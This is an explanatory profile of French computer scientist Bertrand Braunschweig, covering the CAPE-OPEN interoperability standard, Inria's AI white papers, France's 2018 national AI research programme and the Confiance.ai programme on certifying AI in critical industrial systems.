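# Bertrand Braunschweig on trustworthy AI and French research programmes

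## Who is Bertrand Braunschweig, and what did Inria's 2016 white paper ask of AI research?

Bertrand Braunschweig is a French computer scientist known for his work on trustworthy AI, meaning AI whose makers can show that it has the properties its users and regulators need. Those properties include safety, security, robustness (how well a system keeps giving correct outputs when something disturbs its inputs) and explainability (how far people can find out why it gave a particular output). He has directed two centres of Inria, France's national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics. He has also coordinated the national AI research programme and been scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai, a French industrial and academic programme on AI for critical systems.

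His views matter mostly because of those posts. He coordinated the documents that set out Inria's AI research agenda. He came to that job from the oil industry, where he had spent years getting competing software companies to agree on a technical standard. Much of the work under his name is joint or institutional, so it helps to check whose opinion each document gives.

### From the oil industry to Inria

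Braunschweig trained as an engineer at ENSIIE, a French engineering school, took a doctorate at Paris-Dauphine and later obtained his habilitation, a senior French research qualification, at Paris VI. According to the OECD's biographical page, *Bertrand Braunschweig*, he began his career in the petroleum industry, researching AI and system dynamics, which models how the parts of a system change over time through feedback. He then joined IFP, the French petroleum institute, to lead its AI research. Editions Technip, his publisher, credits him with editing two volumes on AI in the petroleum industry. He was president of AFIA, the French association for AI, for four years.

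In 2006 he moved to the ANR, France's research funding agency, and from January 2009 he headed its department for information and communication technologies. He then directed Inria's Rennes centre for four years, advised Inria's president on AI, and directed the Saclay centre from early 2016 to early 2019. He also directed the national AI research programme, which Inria's *Programme national de recherche en IA* (2019) dates to 28 November 2018. His latest recorded post is the one at Confiance.ai, listed on Futuribles' undated author page, *BRAUNSCHWEIG Bertrand*. His present position is unclear because *Trustworthy AI*, a page from IRT SystemX, the institute that led Confiance.ai, describes the programme as completed.

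### CAPE-OPEN

Oil and chemical companies design their plants with process simulators, programs that calculate what happens to a fluid as it passes through reactors, heat exchangers and distillation columns. No simulator models every process well. A simulator built for the oil industry may model speciality chemicals badly, and one built for oil and gas may not handle solids forming in the mixture. A company with a better model of its own reactor used to have to write a custom "wrapper" to connect that model to the simulator it had bought. According to CO-LaN, the non-profit body that maintains the CAPE-OPEN standard, these wrappers were hard to keep working when the vendor released a new version and could not be used with another vendor's simulator.

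CAPE-OPEN (CAPE stands for computer-aided process engineering) replaced the custom wrappers with one published set of interfaces. Its designers divided a simulator into an environment, where the engineer lays out the plant, and components that each do one job, such as modelling a distillation column or computing physical properties. The CAPE-OPEN Consortium's *CAPE-OPEN Synthesis Report* (1999) describes how the two connect.

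Suppose an engineer wants to put supplier B's reactor model into supplier A's simulator. The reactor component has ports, each with a direction and a type (material, energy or information). The simulator gets these ports by calling a standard function, GetPorts, and attaches the plant's streams to them. Each material port comes with a "material object", software that represents the fluid at that point. When the simulator triggers the calculation, the reactor component requests properties of the incoming fluid, such as its density, from the material object, which gets them from a thermodynamics package that may come from supplier C. The component then calculates what leaves the reactor and sets the values on the outlet's material object. None of the suppliers needs the others' source code. Braunschweig (2005), in *Software Interoperability for Petroleum Applications*, compared such interfaces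 to contracts between the software that requests a service and the component that provides it.

Vendors had reason to be wary, since a customer who can swap components can also leave. Braunschweig listed avoiding "vendor lock-in" among the benefits in that article. When he took over as project manager in 1996, a first bid for EU funding had already failed, and it was doubtful whether the partners would stay together for another. In its farewell note to him, CO-LaN praised his patience, good humour and grasp of how Brussels worked. The second bid succeeded, and he led the project from January 1997 to June 1999.

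The division of labour probably helped. The customers, among them BASF, Bayer, BP, DuPont, Elf and ICI, sat on the steering committee, which IFP chaired. The vendors sat on the technical committee and did much of the drafting. AspenTech led the drafting of the thermodynamics interface, and its competitor Hyprotech led the drafting of the interface for unit operations, such as reactors and columns. QuantiSci, a consultancy, acted as the "neutral" adviser and supplied the software for testing the specifications. SimSci, another vendor, cut back to a consultative role after an internal restructuring and delivered no prototype.

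The partners also had to build on two rival technologies for passing calls between programs, Microsoft's COM and the CORBA standard, both of which were still changing. *CAPE-OPEN* (Jarke, Köller and colleagues, 1999), which Braunschweig co-wrote, describes how the partners dealt with this by first agreeing on more abstract models. They then wrote the interfaces for both technologies. By the end of the project, AspenTech and Hyprotech could demonstrate components moving between their products, according to the EU's record of the results, CORDIS's *Next generation computer aided process engineering open simulation environment*.

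Braunschweig also led a follow-up project, which lasted until 2002, and was CO-LaN's first president until 2004. In a talk that year, according to CO-LaN's summary, he reported that most process simulation software now included CAPE-OPEN. By then, AspenTech was legally obliged to implement the standard in its Aspen Hysys simulator, under an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission over its purchase of Hyprotech. To explain why rivals cooperate, Braunschweig draws on the economists Brandenburger and Nalebuff's idea of "co-opetition", in which firms work together to create a market and compete over how to divide it.

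### Why a learned program is hard to certify

A CAPE-OPEN interface fixes how a component receives a request and returns an answer, but it does not establish that the answer is right. Safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls and car brakes, can kill, injure or cause serious damage if they fail, so somebody has to establish this before they go into service. The formal step is certification, in which a recognised body finds that a product or process meets stated requirements.

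With conventional software this is laborious, but engineers know what they are checking. The specification for a braking controller might require full pressure within a set time whenever the pedal passes a certain point. A programmer writes code to do that, a reviewer can trace each part of the code to a requirement, and testers compare the code's behaviour with the specification, sometimes using mathematical proof. David Sadek, then research director at the Institut Mines-Télécom, defined "provability" for French parliamentarians at a hearing on 19 January 2017. According to the transcript in the Assemblée nationale's *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, it is the ability to show that an intelligent system does what people expect of it, and only that.

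Nobody can describe in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. To build a program that spots pedestrians in camera images, developers therefore collect labelled images and run an algorithm that adjusts a very large number of internal values until the program's outputs match the labels. There is no complete specification to trace the result back to, and a reviewer learns very little from reading the internal values. Testing on more images gives an error rate for images of that kind, but not a guarantee, because fog or a new camera may produce images unlike any in the training data. Slight, deliberate changes to the input can also cause wrong answers. In *Building trust*, Julien Chiaroni (2021) still described the safety of software in systems that incorporate AI as a question without an answer. He was then directing the French state's challenge on the security, reliability and certification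 of such systems.

### The five challenges of 2016

Inria had raised the problem five years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence*, the white paper Braunschweig coordinated. It was the first in a series of Inria white papers, and 45 researchers from the institute and its partners contributed, so its positions are Inria's collective view and not his alone. Much of the text presents Inria's own research teams, and the specialist sections are ordered by how many teams Inria had in each field, which doesn't necessarily reflect the field's importance.

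The paper opens with a short story about a man called Sam and his household robot, Toi.Net, whose name is a pun on the maidservant's name in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*. The story is the easiest introduction to the five "generic challenges" that come later, though the contributors do not connect the two.

Situated AI is AI that operates in the physical world. It has to take in sensor data, work out its context, act, and keep functioning as conditions vary. For example, when Sam's bracelet registers abnormal blood pressure, Toi.Net has to find a box of pills that is on the nightstand, or perhaps in the bathroom.

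The contributors discuss trust under the human-in-the-loop challenge. They argue that people will not trust or accept a system if they cannot understand what it is doing, so it must be able to explain its behaviour and justify its decisions in some way. It must also adapt to different users. In the white paper's breakfast scene, the robot Toi.Net relays a politician's claim that unemployment, at 3.2 million, is at its highest since 2004. Sam doubts it, so the robot checks and reports a figure of 3.4 million for 2015, with the source. Sam can also tell the robot to stop bringing him news of Miss France (Eurovision, in the second edition).

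Inria called for openness to other disciplines because AI usually ends up as one part of a larger system. Its developers therefore need to work with specialists in verification, networks or interface design, and with people from outside computing, such as psychologists, economists and lawyers. For example, Inria's Orpailleur team in Nancy, which extracts knowledge from databases, had a biologist, chemists and a physician working alongside its computer scientists.

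Multitasking was a challenge because many AI systems of 2016 did one thing well and little else. Google DeepMind's program had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol at Go, but it played only Go. A household robot has to memorise facts, learn new concepts, move things and deal with people at the same time.

Validation and certification come last. The contributors note that classical software is already difficult to verify and certify, even though usable tools exist, some of them from Inria's teams. They call applying those tools to complex AI systems "an overwhelming undertaking", but one that researchers must take on if anyone wants to use such systems in aircraft, nuclear power plants or hospitals.

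Inria's white paper also says that certification is hardest for systems that meet the other expectations on its list, a point that deserves more than the single paragraph it gets. Elsewhere, the paper calls for "never-ending" learning, in which a system keeps revising its beliefs while it runs. A certificate, though, covers the system that the certifying body examined. Nobody is at risk if Toi.Net learns to drop a news topic, but if aircraft software changes its behaviour in service, the evidence that engineers gathered beforehand describes a different system. The paragraph on certification identifies a research problem but proposes no method for systems that change, or even for the simpler case of systems that stay fixed.

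Braunschweig took the same list to the 2017 parliamentary hearing, where he stood in for Inria's chief executive, Antoine Petit. His wording on certification was close to the paper's, except that he now singled out systems containing machine learning as the harder case. He spent longer on the relationship between scientific models and machine learning. Scientists spend much of their time building physical, mathematical and symbolic models, he told the parliamentarians, but learning algorithms largely ignore these and work from raw data. He wanted the models to improve what the algorithms learn and the results to refine the models, and called this something of a Grail. He presented this preference as Inria's, though it also fits his own years of work on process simulation. Patrick Aknin, scientific director of SystemX, told the same hearing that weak explanations of automated decisions, and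 their lack of provability, were holding back the use of AI.

Beyond the five challenges, the white paper lists other desirable properties, some of which the contributors thought out of reach in the near term. These include privacy and the ability to handle very large amounts of data. The most demanding is giving norms and values to AI, which they judged to go "far beyond current science and technologies". Their example is a robot that is on its way to buy milk for its owner and must decide whether to stop to help a person whose life is in danger. The instruction to buy milk does not mention strangers, so the robot would need a ranking of what matters that nobody had spelled out for this case. The contributors also ask whether powerful AI might make "artificial terrorists" possible, but the paper covers the wider debates about AI's dangers in a separate chapter.

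### What the 2021 edition changed

The second edition, which Inria Chile translated into Spanish as Braunschweig's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), drops the headings "situated AI" and "human-in-the-loop". Trustworthy co-adaptation between humans and AI systems replaces them at the top. This heading covers data science that non-experts can use, robots and other interactive systems that keep adapting to people, and connected autonomous vehicles. The edition keeps openness and multitasking, and suggests approaching multitasking with specialised subsystems that cooperate, each on its own part of the problem. Alongside scaling up, it adds scaling down, for industries that have little data or must run AI on small embedded computers.

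A separate entry also covers trust, fairness, transparency and accountability. The contributors expect trust to come from a combination of factors, including demonstrated robustness, models that users can interpret or audit, and confidence intervals on the results. They say there are dozens of reports on fairness but practically no solutions so far. They still discuss the milk-buying robot and still judge that values lie far beyond current science.

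The chapter on machine learning treats explainability partly as a substitute for other guarantees, such as formal verification, certification or compliance with standards. The contributors write that critical systems need it when those guarantees are missing, but they had found no fully satisfactory explanation technique. In a footnote, they respond to some deep-learning specialists who object that patients trust their doctors without asking for explanations. They agree, but point out that doctors train for years and hold a diploma that certifies their abilities.

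AI did not yet have much of an equivalent. The passage on validation and certification keeps the 2016 argument and adds that validation compares a system with its own specifications, while certification also requires norms and standards to judge it against. ISO, the international standards organisation, and other bodies had started to write these for AI, which the contributors described as a long-term mission that had only just begun.

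## What did France's national AI research programme and the book that followed set out to do?

Between the two editions of Inria's white paper, the French government developed a national AI strategy. Braunschweig moved from listing research problems to directing the programme that coordinated AI research across the country.

### France IA and the Villani report

The government's first attempt was France IA, a consultation held in early 2017 under President François Hollande. Seventeen working groups met between 20 January and 14 March and produced about fifty proposals on research, training, industry and public debate. Braunschweig, who then headed Inria's Saclay centre, was one of three people due to present the results on 21 March, according to the French government's *La stratégie IA en France* (2017). The government's press file attributes none of the proposals to him.

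One group counted more than 250 research teams and about 5,300 researchers, over 4,000 of them outside the Paris region. The government promised shared computing facilities, a scheme to attract and keep researchers, and an interdisciplinary AI centre. All three ideas returned on a larger scale in 2018. A critical commentary, *Les hauts et les bas du plan France Intelligence Artificielle*, objected that the organisers assumed innovation runs in a straight line from laboratories to companies. It also noted that there were groups for autonomous vehicles, customer relations and finance but none for health, although the government asked the health sector to write an AI strategy by the end of the year.

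Hollande left office that May. In September the new prime minister gave Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, six months to propose a strategy. In *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) ranked French AI researchers among the best in the world but described their expertise as scattered among universities, the selective *grandes écoles*, and national research bodies such as the CNRS, Inria and the CEA. They suspected that this was why AI researchers had weak links with other disciplines and with industry.

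They were at least as worried about researchers leaving. A new public-sector researcher, after eight years of higher education, earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage, while Facebook and Google were hiring in Paris. Only about 12% of applications to the ANR had succeeded in 2016 and 2017, so researchers spent much of their time applying for funding. The researchers who left also taught, and master's courses were already turning away good students.

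Villani and colleagues proposed four to six interdisciplinary institutes of artificial intelligence ("3IA"), where researchers, students and company engineers would work side by side. Each would have its own specialities and offer higher pay and much less paperwork. They also wanted a supercomputer for AI research and starting salaries at least twice as high. They called the validation and certification of AI a strategic research topic, two years after Inria's white paper had listed it as a challenge. France was strong in the mathematical proof of software, and they expected major advances if specialists in that field worked with AI researchers.

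### The research programme of November 2018

President Emmanuel Macron announced France's AI strategy in March 2018, with €1.5 billion of public money over his term. The research part followed on 28 November. It aimed to give France a lasting place among the world's top five countries for AI expertise and to make it the European leader in AI research. The French government's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018) lists a budget of €1.023 billion, with €665 million from the state and the rest from companies, the European Commission and other partners.

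| Part | Purpose | Planned total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3IA institutes | A network of institutes with 150 research chairs | 300 |
| Talent | 40 chairs outside the institutes, and doctoral funding | 80 |
| Cooperation | International research, especially with Germany | 115 |
| Computing | A supercomputer, part of a later European machine, and support staff | 198 |
| Research with industry | Joint laboratories with smaller firms, and applied research institutes | 130 |
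| Grand challenges | AI for medical diagnosis, and the security, reliability and certification of AI systems | 200 |

The government also promised the ANR €100 million for AI projects, but its budget table has no line for this. The money is probably part of the €115 million for cooperation, because the joint programme with Germany was to cost only €3 million a year. The grand challenge on certification later led to Confiance.ai.

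Ministers set the aims and the budget. Inria's job was to propose actions, coordinate the organisations that carried them out, run the network of institutes and report once a year to a committee of ministries. Other bodies made the selections. An international jury assessed the proposed institutes and the 40 extra chairs, the ANR handled the applications and the money, and the government's Innovation Council picked the grand challenges.

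Inria initially led PRAIRIE, the candidate institute in Paris, so it had a stake in the result, and the outside jury was an important safeguard. As director of the programme, Braunschweig could influence what Inria proposed. But neither the government's press file nor Inria's April 2019 slides, which list him as the contact, credit him with a particular proposal or funding decision. He is easy to confuse with Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the whole AI strategy and appeared before parliament's science office in that role, as OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 53* (2019) records.

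### What the programme delivered

France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, has since examined the strategy's first phase, from 2018 to 2022, in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). It found that the state planned to spend €1.527 billion on the whole strategy and committed about €1.272 billion. Research received €588 million, more than the €445 million planned. University training other than doctorates received nothing, although the plan had set aside €128 million for it. The court uses different spending categories from the 2018 press file, so the two sets of figures don't match.

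Four institutes opened, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, with 150 chairs between them. Inria, which coordinated the programme, estimates that over four years the institutes and their partners brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. Outside the institutes, there were 43 more chairs, slightly above the target, and about 300 doctoral contracts.

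The supercomputer, Jean Zay, began operating in 2019 with a capacity of 16 petaflop/s (million billion calculations per second), compared with 200 for Summit in the United States. Extensions raised Jean Zay's capacity to 37 petaflop/s by June 2022, but after each one researchers still requested more computing time than was available. Most of them paid nothing because access was free for open research. French-backed research also produced Bloom, a language model that the Cour des comptes considers comparable to GPT-3, but nobody brought together the companies and money needed to turn it into something like ChatGPT.

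France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, and the court ranks it third in the world for AI research and training. Such a fast rise in the index probably has more to do with recent events, such as the growth of French generative AI companies, than with institutes that a jury chose in 2019.

The court harshly criticised the strategy's management. More than twenty organisations helped run the strategy, and officials gradually stopped tracking progress indicators. When the auditors asked for reliable spending figures, the ministries had great difficulty reconstructing them. Recruitment from abroad fell short, and only 8% of the institutes' chairs were international. The grand challenges lost momentum when their directors left.

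The state distributed much of the money through a succession of short-term calls for projects. The most serious criticism from the Cour des comptes, which echoes Villani's diagnosis, is that this could fragment French research further. The jury for the institutes gave more weight to the proposals than to the strength of the universities behind them, and Paris-Saclay, one of the country's major universities, was not selected. The institutes were not fully under way until 2021, by which time some of their plans risked being out of date. Even so, the court credits the first phase with starting to organise French AI research around recognised centres. In a 2023 evaluation, it had concluded that putting research first kept France from falling behind.

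### The Global Forum and the Global Partnership on AI

In its 2018 plans the government also called for an "IPCC of AI", named after the panel that assesses climate science for the world's governments. France and Canada pursued the idea through the G7, where it became the Global Partnership on AI. To prepare for the Partnership, Braunschweig and Malik Ghallab, an AI researcher at the CNRS, co-chaired the programme committee of the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, held in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2019. Braunschweig and Ghallab explain in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021) that the Forum was meant to give the Partnership's working groups some initial material. The committee included Stuart Russell, Fei-Fei Li and Kate Crawford. The Forum had five workshops and eight technical sessions.

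Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Partnership in June 2020, with centres of expertise in Paris and Montreal and a secretariat at the OECD. Its four main working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Braunschweig and Ghallab note that the Forum's sessions on data and on work match two of these groups directly. This overlap shows a common agenda, but not how much the groups used the Forum's material. In July 2024 the Partnership's members and the OECD agreed to combine it with the OECD's work on AI, keeping the Partnership's name.

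### The editors' argument

The 2021 book came out of the Forum. Braunschweig, who had left Inria by then, wrote the preface and introduction with his co-editor, Ghallab, with no indication of which opinions are whose. The other fourteen chapters are by the Forum's organisers, moderators and speakers.

Braunschweig and Ghallab base much of their argument on the difference between market acceptance and social acceptability. Millions of people may adopt a convenient service whose drawbacks are largely hidden. Before calling it socially acceptable, the editors would also want to know how it affects jobs, social cohesion, human rights, the environment and future generations. They concede that societies may disagree about what is desirable, so this test is hard to apply.

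They do not expect competition to solve the problem, because it advances AI quickly but towards narrow, short-term goals. Political action depends on public understanding, which lags behind the technology. They also see too little incentive to study risks. In a survey they cite, 58% of 2,360 large companies had adopted AI, but only 13% of the adopters were doing anything to reduce its risks. In their view, researchers don't control the field either, but they can choose what they work on and tell the public about AI's limitations.

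The introduction lists risks including failures in health care and transport, biased decisions, manipulation of opinion, tacit collusion between pricing programs, and autonomous weapons. It does not estimate how likely or serious each one is, so it is little help in deciding which to tackle first.

The editors reviewed the governance work of UNESCO, the OECD, the European Commission's expert group and the industry-founded Partnership on AI. They thought principles were converging globally, citing a comparison of 36 documents, most of which covered the same themes. They hoped that the Global Partnership would add scientific analysis and practical experiments. They described its members as like-minded countries with the same democratic values, which presumably makes agreement easier. The Global Partnership also left out China, which the French government had named alongside the United States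 as dominating AI.

In the book's last chapter, *A Framework for Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence and its Governance*, Ala-Pietilä and Smuha (2021) address the same problem. They argue for a level playing field that protects citizens worldwide and allows competition and useful innovation. They want countries to cooperate on data and digital infrastructure as well as AI.

### What the contributors argued about trust

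"Trustworthy AI" has seven authors, each responsible for one section. Virginia Dignum, of Umeå University, argues that responsibility always stays with people and organisations. She thinks that calling machines "responsible" can excuse people and organisations, when using AI ought to make them more accountable. She also warns against a single definition of requirements such as transparency, because what people need to know depends on how they use the system.

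Raja Chatila, of Sorbonne University, goes further and argues that machines cannot make ethical decisions, because ethics requires the capacity to deliberate and act freely, but a computer works within possibilities that programmers have defined, directly or through training. He concludes that nobody should hand a machine a decision that calls for ethical deliberation and has critical consequences.

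Chatila mentions autonomous weapons and automated driving. The rule is easier to apply to weapons, since an army can require a person to choose the target, while a self-driving car may have no time to hand back control before a crash. He could answer that the car's designers made the ethical decision when they decided how it would react, which would bring him close to Dignum's position.

Katharina Morik, of TU Dortmund University, uses an advertisement next to search results to show why explaining a system is harder than it sounds. The search engine auctions the space, companies bid on behalf of brands, and the brands adjust their websites to improve their chances. Several of these participants use machine learning, and their systems affect one another.

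Suppose a user asks why an advertisement appeared and learns that similar people clicked on it. The user will probably think of people with the same interests or personality. But the system may have turned each user into a list of a thousand weighted numbers, treated each list as a direction in space, and measured similarity by the angle between those directions. The explanation is true, but it gives the user the wrong idea of what "similar" means.

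Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, ends the chapter with the conditions for "provably beneficial" AI. According to the chapter's abstract, the worry is that a system may optimise an objective that doesn't match the values its designers had in mind. In a separate chapter, Russell and the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure discuss education, health care, science and the environment. As Braunschweig and Ghallab summarise it, they conclude that neither hand-built knowledge nor machine learning alone can solve problems in these areas, and that researchers need to combine the two. Braunschweig had made a similar case to parliament in 2017.

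Chatila's other contribution is closest to the certification problem in Inria's white papers. Engineers already use the term "dependability" for service that people can justifiably trust. It includes reliability, safety, protection against improper changes, and ease of repair, and the aircraft industry has well-developed methods for establishing these properties. Chatila complains that developers of learning systems have largely ignored or played down such methods. He doesn't think better techniques would be enough, because companies may not use them unless pushed to, so he also asks for technical standards, audits, certification by independent authorities, and regulation that makes these checks compulsory.

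## How did Confiance.ai try to make industrial AI trustworthy, and where do standards come in?

Chatila had asked for standards and compulsory checks as well as better engineering. France's grand challenge on the security, reliability and certification of AI systems addressed similar needs through three pillars. One dealt with standards and regulation, and another with evaluating applications. Confiance.ai, the technical pillar, was meant to develop engineering methods and tools.

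The programme began in 2021 with a budget of €45 million over four years. Its founding members included Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales, Valeo and Air Liquide, along with Inria and the CEA. Calls for further partners brought the total to nearly fifty, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024). Braunschweig was the scientific coordinator, and managers from Thales and Air Liquide chaired the steering and executive committees. Many teams developed the methods, so they can't be credited to him personally.

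### From data to deployment

In *The wall of safety for AI* (2022), Braunschweig, Rodolphe Gelin of Renault and François Terrier of the CEA describe the approach after the programme's first year. The paper opens with five "walls" that could halt AI's progress, but most of it is about what engineers should do.

They organised the programme around four stages in building a learned component: managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. A further strand covered methods for engineering and certifying the whole system. Something can go wrong at any stage. For example, the training images may include none from the night shift, or a vehicle's onboard computer may be too limited to run the version that engineers tested.

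Within this structure the partners identified more than 40 specific challenges, in three groups:

- **Engineering systems that contain AI.** This covers robustness, proof, monitoring, and keeping a component's properties intact on small embedded computers.
- **Data and knowledge.** Engineers need to prepare data, add to it when there is too little, and define the conditions that it should represent.
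- **Interaction with people.** Designers, certifiers and final users all need to understand the system, though not in the same way.

Braunschweig and his co-authors admit that in the first phases "trustworthy" could be read as "safe". The programme kept the broader word to leave room for other things that make AI beneficial, but its immediate aim was to ensure, evaluate and certify safety. That focus made sense for companies that build aircraft and cars, but it left the early work with little to offer on fairness or privacy, which their paper lists among the trust objectives it takes from ISO. The partners also left dedicated work on cybersecurity for later.

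### Knowing when to stop

One challenge was to build components that monitor whether they are still inside their operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. Braunschweig and colleagues break this into three tasks. Engineers first define the domain as formally as they can, then add a mechanism that raises an alert when the system approaches a boundary and another that stops the system once it has crossed one.

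For illustration, suppose engineers have established that a camera inspecting factory parts works when the average brightness of the image is between 80 and 180 on a scale of 0 to 255. The monitor could warn staff when brightness falls below 90 or rises above 170, so that someone can fix a lamp. Below 80 or above 180, it would withhold the program's result and send the part to a human inspector.

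Brightness is easy to measure, but an unfamiliar kind of stain is harder because engineers may not have thought to include it when defining the operational design domain (ODD). Stopping is also much simpler for a machine in a factory than for an aircraft in flight, where something else has to take over. In 2022, defining and managing ODDs were still listed among the next steps.

### Renault's welds

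The programme tested its tools on problems supplied by its industrial members. For example, Valeo provided road scenes and Airbus provided aerial photographs. A problem qualified only if it involved an AI feature that some authority objected to using, the data were accessible, and the person responsible for the product took part. Companies were sometimes reluctant to share this much, so the programme also planned to let them try its methods privately. The authors thought this might be the better test, because nobody had designed the methods around those cases.

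Renault's case was a neural network that assesses the quality of chassis welds from photographs. It was meant to help a human operator find defects in these welds, which matter for the vehicle's safety. Renault used a neural network partly because people without software expertise could train it. The classifier performed very well, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it.

If one weld in a hundred is bad, a program that approves every weld is 99% accurate but finds no defects. In *AITA*, the preface to a symposium on assessing AI's trustworthiness, Braunschweig and six co-authors call accuracy on its own "a highly misleading metric" (Braunschweig, Buijsman et al., 2024).

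The programme had to build arguments that the quality managers might accept. Some came from noise tests, in which engineers altered photographs of welds to simulate camera problems such as dead pixels, motion blur, loss of focus and changes in lighting. They increased each disturbance step by step and recorded how the classifier's errors changed.

The resulting curves show how sensitive the classifier is to each disturbance, but not whether it is good enough, and the paper sets no pass mark. Braunschweig and colleagues say the system's owner has to help decide which kinds of noise are relevant, how strong they can realistically get, and how the results relate to the factory's quality requirements.

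### From a noise test to a proof

A noise test covers only the disturbances that the testers tried. The paper also lists methods for making neural networks more robust, including randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee about every sufficiently small change to an image.

The method makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The original classifier judges every copy, and the most frequent answer becomes the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier. Let pA be the probability of the most frequent answer under this noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

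radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In a made-up example, not a Renault result, σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 ("good weld") and pB = 0.1 ("bad weld"). Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula works because moving the image a given distance can change these probabilities by only a limited amount. A change of size 0.64, which is 1.28 times σ, can at worst lower the probability of "good weld" from 0.9 to 0.5 and raise that of "bad weld" from 0.1 to 0.5. With any smaller change, "good weld" remains more likely.

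In practice, engineers estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies. They use a cautiously low value for pA and a cautiously high one for pB, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level.

A radius of 0.64 also allows only a small change to the image. The total change is calculated by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values. If they run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, a total of 0.64 changes each value by less than half of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A dimmer lamp would easily exceed that. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, and that answer could be wrong. For a factory, the noise test may well be more useful, because it can cover large, realistic disturbances even though it proves nothing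 about the cases between those tested.

### What the explanation maps showed

The quality managers might also want to know whether the classifier was using the weld or something irrelevant in the background. The programme tried several methods for marking the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The easiest to understand is occlusion, which covers one patch of the photograph at a time and measures how much the classifier's score changes. A large change suggests that the patch mattered.

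The maps showed that the classifier relied particularly on one part of the weld. Braunschweig and colleagues thought that a developer could use the maps to check the model, an inspector on the production line could use them during quality checks, and a quality manager might be persuaded by them that the system bases its decision on the right evidence.

The last of these is the weakest. A map shows which pixels were important but not how the classifier interpreted them, so a classifier can use the right part of a weld image and still misjudge a crack. The partners had tested about a dozen explanation methods and tools and found that none was a full solution. The paper doesn't describe the failings of each, but it notes that users, designers and certifiers need different explanations, and that methods vary with the type of data. A heat map for images, for example, can't explain a result based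 on a table of numbers.

Some AI components allow even less inspection. For example, carmakers buy smart cameras from suppliers who don't disclose the code or the training data. For these components, the authors expected the programme to help more with good questions to ask the supplier than with technical tools.

### What the programme delivered

In March 2024 the partners presented an end-to-end method for engineering AI-based critical systems. They opened the method and a catalogue of open-source components to outside researchers and companies. The catalogue has over 100 components, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site. They cover the life cycle of data and models, evaluation, deployment, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement.

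IRT SystemX reports that Air Liquide used the programme's work to improve a system that counts gas bottles from camera images. Rain, snow and darkness had caused errors. Software now removes the droplets and snowflakes and makes night images look like daytime ones before they reach the counting model, so it needs no retraining. Precision rose above 98%. Thales added synthetic images to its training data for spotting objects in aerial photographs and evaluated the results with the programme's trust measures. IRT SystemX calls this work initial steps towards industrial deployment.

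Renault's weld inspection was the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. IRT SystemX says the tools suited the case perfectly, but it does not say that the quality managers changed their minds or that the factory put the system into service. All of these results come from the organisation that led the programme. They are decent evidence that companies tried the tools on real problems, but much weaker evidence that the tools are enough to get a critical system certified.

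The programme ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA. IRT SystemX and several industrial companies then founded the European Trustworthy AI Association to maintain and spread the results. Its profile on the events platform b2match describes it as a non-profit launched in 2025. The association shares the Confiance.ai guidelines and tools as open source and updates them with research partners. IRT SystemX says the association also brings in regulators and certification organisations, and wants it to lead a European "third way" in AI.

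### Braunschweig on standards and certification

The 2022 paper and the symposium preface both discuss standards and certification, but neither takes a position on whether the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, is a good law. Braunschweig co-wrote both, so they don't show what he would say alone.

The 2022 paper separates technical reasons for trust, such as robustness, from social ones, such as a label awarded by a trusted third party, and treats the two as complementary. It also says that Confiance.ai aimed to give companies the means to certify their own products, rather than to supply certified products. This answers part of the challenge in Inria's white paper but leaves open who decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

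Beyond safety, the preface describes AI engineers as facing a mixture of regulations, standards and certification procedures, and struggling to translate values into "concrete standards that can be used in assessment". It calls for social scientists and humanities scholars to help. It adds that the properties a system needs depend on its use, and that technical measures need support from good governance inside the organisations that build and use AI.

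Braunschweig chaired the symposium, which took place from 27 to 29 March 2023 as part of a series run by AAAI, an international association for AI research. His co-organisers came from universities, Thales and the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. Papers covered tools for checking data quality, confidence measures for object detection, and conformity assessment under the AI Act, which was not yet law. One examined how deleting people's data from a trained model affects its fairness, an example of two goals that may conflict. Braunschweig later edited a journal collection from the event, *AI Trustworthiness Evaluation*, with Juliette Mattioli of Thales and Eva Thelisson of the AI Transparency Institute.

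In 2022 Confiance.ai also signed a memorandum with VDE, a German technology organisation, to develop a Franco-German certification label for responsible AI. Two years later, IRT SystemX still described it as a future label. ActuIA says the partners meant to align it with the AI Act's standards, which were also behind schedule.

### How a European standard gets legal force

The AI Act sets duties according to risk. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in recruitment, education or critical infrastructure, must meet requirements, including ones on data, human oversight and robustness. The law states these in general terms. For example, it requires an appropriate level of robustness but doesn't specify how much blur an image classifier must withstand.

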